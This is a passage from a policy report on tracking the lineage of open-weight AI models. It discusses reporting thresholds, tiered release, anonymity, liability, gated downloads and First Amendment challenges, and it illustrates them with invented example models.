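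Only part of NTIA's advice survived. NTIA had written its report under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The government kept and expanded some of its ability to test models, with a focus on China. A House spending bill for 2026 set aside $10 million for NIST to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far they were behind American ones (The Star, *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities*, 2026).

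This gives the government a better idea of what some models can do, but not of who has them or what people have built from them. A small programme could fill much of this gap by saving monthly copies of repository records, running weight tests on the most widely used derivatives, and publishing the results. It would need no new reporting duty, because the records and weights are already public.

### Tiered release

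Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose basing how openly a model is released on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded agreed safety limits but was valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank give vetted scientists access to sensitive data. Other researchers could run the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights.

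Of the proposals here, only the restricted tier would give trackers a list of everyone who received a copy. Each copy could also carry its own weight pattern to help trace a leak. But the list is complete only until somebody leaks the weights, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. A tiered scheme would also not help with Marram, which would probably have passed any safety test.

The scheme depends on common standards that don't exist yet. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The time gained may also be short, perhaps only months if one country restricts a model and another doesn't. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. Özcan and colleagues suggest, however, that more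 advanced provenance methods might make it safe to release more capable models, which could eventually loosen the tiers.

### How many models would have to report

Requiring a full report on each of 2.5 million public models would make the few reports that matter hard to find. Lawmakers can set a reporting threshold based on the computation used to make a model, its downloads or its users. The choice of measure affects how many models must be reported and which ones.

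Nobody has published how computation or users are distributed across all these models, so this example relies on assumptions:

- The uploaders of 10% of the models used at least 10¹⁹ operations of their own. That is enough to fine-tune a model of Marram's size on about 200 million tokens.
- 14.4% of models have at least 200 lifetime downloads, as in Hugging Face's summer figures.
- 2% have at least 100 users.
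- Each time the limit rises tenfold, a fifth as many models remain above it.

If N₀ models are above the lowest limit and the limit rises tenfold k times, the number that still have to report is:

N = N₀ ÷ 5ᵏ

| Operations | Models | Lifetime downloads | Models | Users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 250,000 | 200 | 360,000 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 50,000 | 2,000 | 72,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
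| 10²¹ | 10,000 | 20,000 | 14,400 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 10²² | 2,000 | 200,000 | 2,880 | 100,000 | 400 |
| 10²³ | 400 | 2 million | 576 | 1 million | 80 |

If each report takes four hours, reporting would take a million hours of work with a limit of 10¹⁹ operations and 40,000 hours with a limit of 10²¹.

The results at the high limits are very uncertain. If only a tenth of the models remained at each step, the last row would be 25, 36 and 5. Hugging Face's spring report found that about half of all models had more than 200 downloads. By that estimate, every figure in the downloads column would be about 3.5 times higher. A regulator can settle that column in a day from the totals Hugging Face publishes for each model, but would need a survey for the other two columns.

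A limit with a sensible number of reports can still miss the models that matter. Here are some invented models under the limits in the middle row:

| Model | Its maker's own computation | Downloads | Users | Which limits it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marram-8B | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1 million | Probably over 100,000 | All three |
| A fine-tune without safeguards | 10¹⁷ | 300,000 | Unknown | Downloads |
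| A dummy for software tests | Almost none | 5 million | None | Downloads |
| A university's model, trained from scratch | 5 × 10²¹ | 600 | 30 | Computation |
| Quill's unpublished fine-tune | 10²⁰ | None | 40,000 | Users |
| Clinic-Letters-8B | 10²⁰ | 900 | 200 | None |

The maker can easily measure computation before release, but a reporting threshold based on it would miss a fine-tuned model without safeguards and include a university model that few people use. Anyone can easily see download counts, but they are a poor measure of danger. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. The number of users is the most relevant measure for a warning, but only hosts and deployers can estimate it.

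Clinic-Letters causes the biggest problem, because Quill's fine-tune may descend from it. If the maker of Clinic-Letters has no duty to name Marram, Quill's operator can truthfully report Clinic-Letters as its base and still not know that the warning applies. The duty to name the base model should therefore apply however few downloads or users a model has, which is practical because software can fill in the field. Limits make more sense for duties that take people's time, such as answering flaw reports, testing a derivative or documenting its data. These duties could apply to the maker of any model that exceeds either the download limit or the user limit, unless the model is obviously a test file.

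People will also try to stay under the limits. An uploader could split a fine-tune into several stages, or spread a model's downloads across ten copies with 15,000 each. The rules should combine all stages by the same maker and all copies with the same weights. A rival could run a script to push someone else's model over the download limit, so counting distinct addresses is better than counting raw downloads.

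A model can also pass a limit two years after release, after its uploader has lost interest or closed the account. The repository and the hosts see the numbers rise, so they should have to notify the uploader. If the uploader doesn't answer within, say, 30 days, the repository should mark the model as unmaintained, and hosts that still offer it should take over the duty to pass on warnings.

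## Keeping open research possible

Many of the people who would have to declare a base model or answer flaw reports are students, hobbyists and university researchers. If the rules are clumsy, some will publish less, and others will publish where trackers can't see.

### What researchers do with weights

Researchers studying a hosted model can only send it text and read the replies. If they have the weights, they can also examine and change the calculations in between, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

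Several results in earlier sections depended on published weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the apparent labelling error in Pythia-2.8b-deduped because its makers had published both the weights and the order of the training text. Anyone who had compared that model with Pythia-2.8b to study the effect of removing duplicates was probably comparing two models trained on the same text. Scharff and colleagues could test whether a watermark survives merging because they had a Llama model to alter. Hugging Face could finish analysing the break-in to its systems because it had GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

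Some of this work needs more than weights. The Pythia check, for example, also required the training data. Landay, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open weight models aren't enough*, says that open weights let users find out whether they can run a model, but not whether they can trust it or build on it.

These examples show that the gains are real, but not how large they are. The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) based its list of likely benefits on an analogy with open-source software. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) agree that openness lets outsiders check AI systems, but add that large companies can use it to entrench their power and rival states can use it to save years of work.

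### Paperwork for small uploaders

AB 2013, California's training data law, shows how easily a disclosure rule can reach hobbyists. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law applies even to free fine-tunes, with no size threshold and no general exemption for open weights. The uploader must publish a summary of the training data covering 12 topics, such as who owns the data, whether it includes personal information and when it was collected.

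If such a summary took two hours, writing one for each of the 243,502 fine-tunes that Wei and colleagues found would take about 487,000 hours, or 270 years of full-time work. Many hobbyists have probably never heard of the law. If most uploaders ignore the rule, the careful ones, such as universities with lawyers, do nearly all the work, and trackers still don't get a complete record.

Size thresholds can spare small uploaders the slow tasks, but the base-model field has to apply to everyone, for the reasons in the last section. The repository can fill in that field from the model's own files and ask the uploader to confirm it. However, the software copies whatever it finds, so it would list a temporary folder as the base model for Tern-8B, and a hurried uploader might confirm the error. The law should therefore penalise only people who knowingly make a false declaration, and let everyone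 else correct mistakes without consequences.

### Uploaders who don't use their names

Two of the best-known claims about where a model came from were made by people who didn't give their full names. A developer known as Fynn revealed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of copying Qwen. The accusation against Huawei remains unproven, but making it public let others test it. A rule requiring every uploader to register a legal name could silence people like these, along with researchers whose employers or governments dislike their results.

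A tracker rarely needs an uploader's name, because the repository can forward warnings. Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response* recommends "anonymous-but-accountable" accounts, which build up a reputation and use a physical security key or biometrics. These requirements would make it harder for one person to open 50 accounts. But reputation systems favour people who are already established, and storing someone's fingerprint or face scan undermines their anonymity.

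Published statistics can also identify people. If a repository reports that a model had one download in Iceland last week, colleagues may be able to guess who downloaded it. The repository can combine small countries or hide counts below ten, but this removes detail about the places where little is known about use.

Researchers may want secrecy only until their paper comes out. A repository could accept a sealed lineage record and publish it six months later. The delay is dangerous if someone finds a flaw in the base model before then, so the repository should search sealed records for that model's hash and privately warn the owners of matching records. Researchers would have to trust the repository, which could leak the records or receive a court order for them.

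### Liability and safe harbours

Tracking can create legal risk even if the tracking law doesn't mention liability. If the maker of Clinic-Letters receives a warning about Marram, a lawyer can later ask what the maker did about it and how soon. Someone who never registered a contact address faces less of this risk.

Developers also worry about being held responsible for what strangers do with their models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophes involving either their own models or other people's derivatives of them. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner accepts transparency about serious security incidents but opposes making developers "indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties later build".

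*Responsibility follows control* proposes dividing responsibility according to who makes each decision, as road-safety law does with carmakers, drivers and bars. Marram's developer would be responsible for warning people promptly, Saltmarsh for repairing its chatbot, and the ferry line for letting the chatbot change bookings. This works less well for merged models, where a fault may come from the combination and none of the parent models' developers could have noticed it.

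A safe harbour, which legally protects people who meet set conditions, would make reporting less risky because a truthful and prompt report could not count as evidence of fault. In American aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run system within ten days usually escape a penalty, and the system has collected a great deal of safety information this way. According to Farahany's summary of his views, Daniel Ho suggests reporting actual harms from AI as people report the side effects of medicines, because policymakers lack evidence for either openness or closure.

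A maker could abuse legal protection for reporting flaws by reporting one and then doing nothing about it, so the protection should lapse if the maker keeps distributing the faulty model without a warning. The protection would also bind only one country's courts, so it would do little to reassure an uploader whose model people use in 60 countries.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a different kind of safe harbour for large laboratories. They would be protected from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, so researchers could plan around future releases. But a promised date puts pressure on the evaluators to approve the model, and small developers would get nothing from the bargain. A government that adopted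 the proposal could also make the protection conditional on publishing the hashes and lineage of each release.

### Withdrawal and hidden channels

Developers sometimes use licences to withdraw from a market without removing any files. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that accept images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, and Tencent has excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from licences for some of its Hunyuan models. These exclusions followed concern about regulation much broader than a requirement for a lineage field, so they don't show that a small reporting duty would make developers withdraw.

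Withdrawing a model through its licence hurts honest users most. A German university would probably obey the licence, while a less careful company could download the same files without disclosing it. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that people will adopt the best models wherever they come from unless trade barriers stop them. If repositories and national laboratories supplied the reference data, foreign developers would avoid most of the work, but neither the repositories nor the laboratories could produce a corrected model.

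Stricter rules can also move models out of sight, as Hawkins and colleagues suspected with deepfake models. If a repository left undeclared models out of search results, some uploaders would fill in the field, but others would share a link in a private chat group, and a tracker would lose the model's card, upload date and download count. A repository should send reminders first, accept late declarations without penalty, and hide a model only if its uploader refuses to answer.

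Vetted researchers could study what the public can't see, such as download logs or sealed lineage records. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets researchers apply for access to the internal data of very large online platforms. Applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation and show that they can protect the data. These conditions are reasonable for sensitive logs, but Fynn might not have met them, so vetted access should supplement public records rather than replace them.

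### Checking identity before a download

A government that wants to know who has a model could require people to identify themselves before they download it. Repositories already have the machinery for this. On Hugging Face, a developer can put a model behind a gate, which works like this:

1. Anyone can see the model's page, but the files are locked.
2. A visitor logs in and agrees to share a username and email address with the developer. The developer can ask for more, such as a name, employer or country.
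3. The site approves the request automatically, or the developer approves it by hand.
4. The visitor's download program sends a personal access code with each request, so the server knows which account is asking.

The developer gets a list of accounts that requested access. Nobody normally checks the names, and an email address may be disposable. The list doesn't show whether anyone ran the model. The bank that copied Marram to 3,000 computers would appear as one employee, and the clinic wouldn't appear at all. Checking identity with a passport or a university login would make the names more reliable but leave the other gaps.

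The list also goes out of date as soon as somebody posts an ungated copy. Meta's first Llama model reached BitTorrent about a week after Meta began taking applications for access. Ordinary users may not notice that they are avoiding a gate, because uploaders routinely post quantised versions of gated models on open pages.

Suppose 1,000 people a day want Marram, an open copy appears after two days, and four in five people use the copy after that. After 30 days, 30,000 people have the model, and the gate has recorded 2,000 + 28 × 200 = 7,600 of them, or about 25%. The gate's records are also a poor sample for an investigator, because anyone planning a crime has the strongest reason to use the open copy.

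Context Fund thinks marking each person's copy to trace leaks may be possible, but opposes it as a default or a legal requirement. Marking copies would also interfere with other tracking, because if every copy had its own hash, a bill of materials could no longer point to one official file unless the developer kept a table linking thousands of hashes to the same version.

Privacy law limits what anyone may do with the list. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), names and email addresses are personal data, and IP addresses often are too. The law still applies when a code replaces a name if the repository can connect the two. Whoever keeps the list needs a lawful reason, may collect only the data needed for its purpose, must delete the data when that purpose ends, and must usually show people their own records on request. Using a flaw-warning list to investigate political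 opponents would be a clear breach. A developer who demands personal data can also lose the open-source exemption in the EU.

A law could require repositories to keep download logs, but it would need to be proportionate. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications for six months to two years. The court objected partly because the directive covered people with no connection to serious crime, and nearly everyone who downloads Marram would have no such connection either. Later rulings have allowed more retention of IP addresses, so a law requiring repositories to keep logs for a short time might survive. The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and investigators can often get a company's logs with a subpoena.

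For Marram, an optional box marked "email me about security flaws" would provide most of the benefit of compulsory registration. Careless users won't tick the box, but they could also give a false address if registration were required. Identity checks make more sense for a restricted release to a few hundred researchers, where the developer can verify each person and a leak would be serious.

### The argument that weights are speech

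In the United States, a tracking law could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The argument against restricting weights runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects computer code.
2. Weights deserve the same protection, because they resemble code or because they embody the expression that a model produces.
3. The law in question restricts people's freedom to publish or receive weights.
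4. The government can't justify the restriction under the test that courts apply.

Two federal appeals courts have held that code can be speech, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). But in *Corley*, the court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

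The claim that the First Amendment protects model weights is the most disputed. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects it because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also reject protection for weights. On the other side, an essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to count as "pure speech" themselves.

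Some defenders base their argument on the model's output instead. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a legal right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set a model's guardrails. For the second point, Barthold cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media companies. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* is less hopeful about that case, because nearly every justice doubted that using AI tools to curate content counts as protected speech.

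Salib answers that speech is protected only if it has a protected speaker, and that a model's output isn't a communication from any person. The First Amendment would then apply to models as it does to loudspeakers, which help people speak, and courts would review laws on them less strictly. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a similar view but accepts that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

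Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for most uploads, since nobody reads a model's weights to learn what the developer thinks. It is weaker when a researcher publishes a fine-tune so that colleagues can check a paper. That upload is part of a scientific argument, and a court might protect it even if there is no general right to distribute weights.

A law requiring permission before model weights are published would be a prior restraint, the type of restriction that American courts distrust most. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) classify limits on open release as prior restraints, even though they doubt that the First Amendment protects weights. The prior-restraint objection is much weaker against a duty to record a base model, because that duty doesn't require anyone's permission.

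It's less clear whether compulsory identity checks would be constitutional. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Requiring identity checks only for Chinese models would look uncomfortably similar. But in 2025 the court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, so an identity check isn't automatically unconstitutional. That decision relied on the state's power to protect children, which would do little to justify checks for a model like Marram.

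Thorlin concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. This is a sensible precaution. When the Supreme Court reviewed film licensing, it required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and a licensing office for weights could offer both.

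### Compelled statements about weights

A developer can challenge a tracking law even if weights aren't speech, because "this model descends from Marram-8B" is a statement, and a law that compels it regulates speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that a court might apply:

| Test | When courts use it | What the government has to show |
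|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, for laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Some compelled commercial disclosures | The statement is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

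The choice of test often decides the case, because laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*. Courts disagree about which test to apply, and some judges would limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

The first big test for AI is xAI's lawsuit to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, which xAI argues compels speech and could expose trade secrets. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law for now. He treated the summaries it requires as likely commercial speech, because they help people compare products, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test and warned that xAI might still win. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.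 The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

Lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws. Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute urged the court to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products, according to its *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*.

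The same court had ruled on California's climate disclosure laws on 9 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the electricity they buy. It applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties, and found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. Companies would have had to collect those figures from others or estimate them. The requirement to report on climate risk failed too, because it called for predictions and value judgements.

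No court has applied this reasoning to model tracking, but the analogy suggests how different duties might fare:

| Duty | Closest part of the ruling | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| A company names the base model in its own product, with the hash | Its own emissions and the electricity it buys | Fairly good |
| A hosting service reports how many customers use a model | Its own emissions | Fairly good |
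| A developer reports what strangers have built from its model | Emissions by third parties | Poor |
| A developer predicts how people might misuse future derivatives | Climate-risk reports | Poor |

The disclosure duties with the best legal prospects are also the most practical, because they cover people's own choices, which people can report accurately. Requiring a company to report a longer lineage is riskier, since it may know only what its supplier has declared. The law should let the company repeat the supplier's statement without vouching for it.

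How courts would rule on the proposed website notice about Chinese models is harder to predict. Courts have upheld country-of-origin labels on meat under *Zauderer*. But Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that judges seem more suspicious of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful, and the Trump administration discussed the notice partly as a deterrent.

A hobbyist may have a stronger First Amendment case against a disclosure rule than a company does. A free fine-tune uploaded for other researchers doesn't propose a sale, so a court might decide that its description isn't commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. Repositories can avoid the problem by voluntarily requiring the base-model field, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private websites. If a government ordered them to require it, the First Amendment question would arise again.

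### Industry, safety researchers and security officials

On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, published a letter supporting open weights. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports their argument that open models increase competition, let organisations control their own data, and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Some signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft rents out servers.

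The letter, which Microsoft hosts, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" but argues against prohibition. Its objection doesn't apply to keeping records, which would make tracing easier. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, appealed to lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026). The group also supports some of what trackers need. Its chief executive, Espinel (2026), wants vulnerability disclosure programmes to reflect the role of open models in defence, and governments to pay for shared testing tools and reference datasets.

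Open-source bodies worry most about small companies. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would hurt start-ups more than the leading laboratories, because start-ups chose open models for the control they give. For example, a company can "pin" a version so that its model doesn't change without its consent. Pinning helps with security audits and repeating experiments, but a company that pinned the original Marram would keep the flaw until somebody warned it.

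Anthropic did not sign the July letter, though it says it opposes a ban on open-weight models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes these models good.

People who worry about AI risks don't all want the same rules either. MacCarthy wants the government's safety review to cover open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* would reserve pre-emptive action for dangers that give no usable warning, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, and doesn't count criminal hacking with open models among them. This is a good argument for waiting to restrict models but a weaker one for waiting to keep records, because nobody can reconstruct a lost lineage after the first serious attack.

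Security officials put the most weight on that last point. The G7 agencies' fields for AI bills of materials and the House committees' call for an early inventory are both meant to create records before they are needed. Critics reply that officials often focus on the wrong problem. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the main obstacles to making weapons of mass destruction are materials, equipment and practical skill, and that foreign models will remain available whatever the United States does. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that Washington recently used its strongest trade tools against conduct involving fraudulent access to closed models and smuggled chips, not open weights. Both objections are stronger against bans than against a requirement to name a base model.

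A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, would let the two sides test their predictions. A tracking duty could expire after four years unless a review found that it worked. The review would need figures from before the duty began on how many uploaders declare a base model, how long a flaw warning takes to reach users, and how many small uploaders stop publishing. Some companies would delay building the necessary systems, hoping the law would lapse, so the first deadlines should come early. Repositories should keep the lineage records even if the duty expires, because people may still be running the models.
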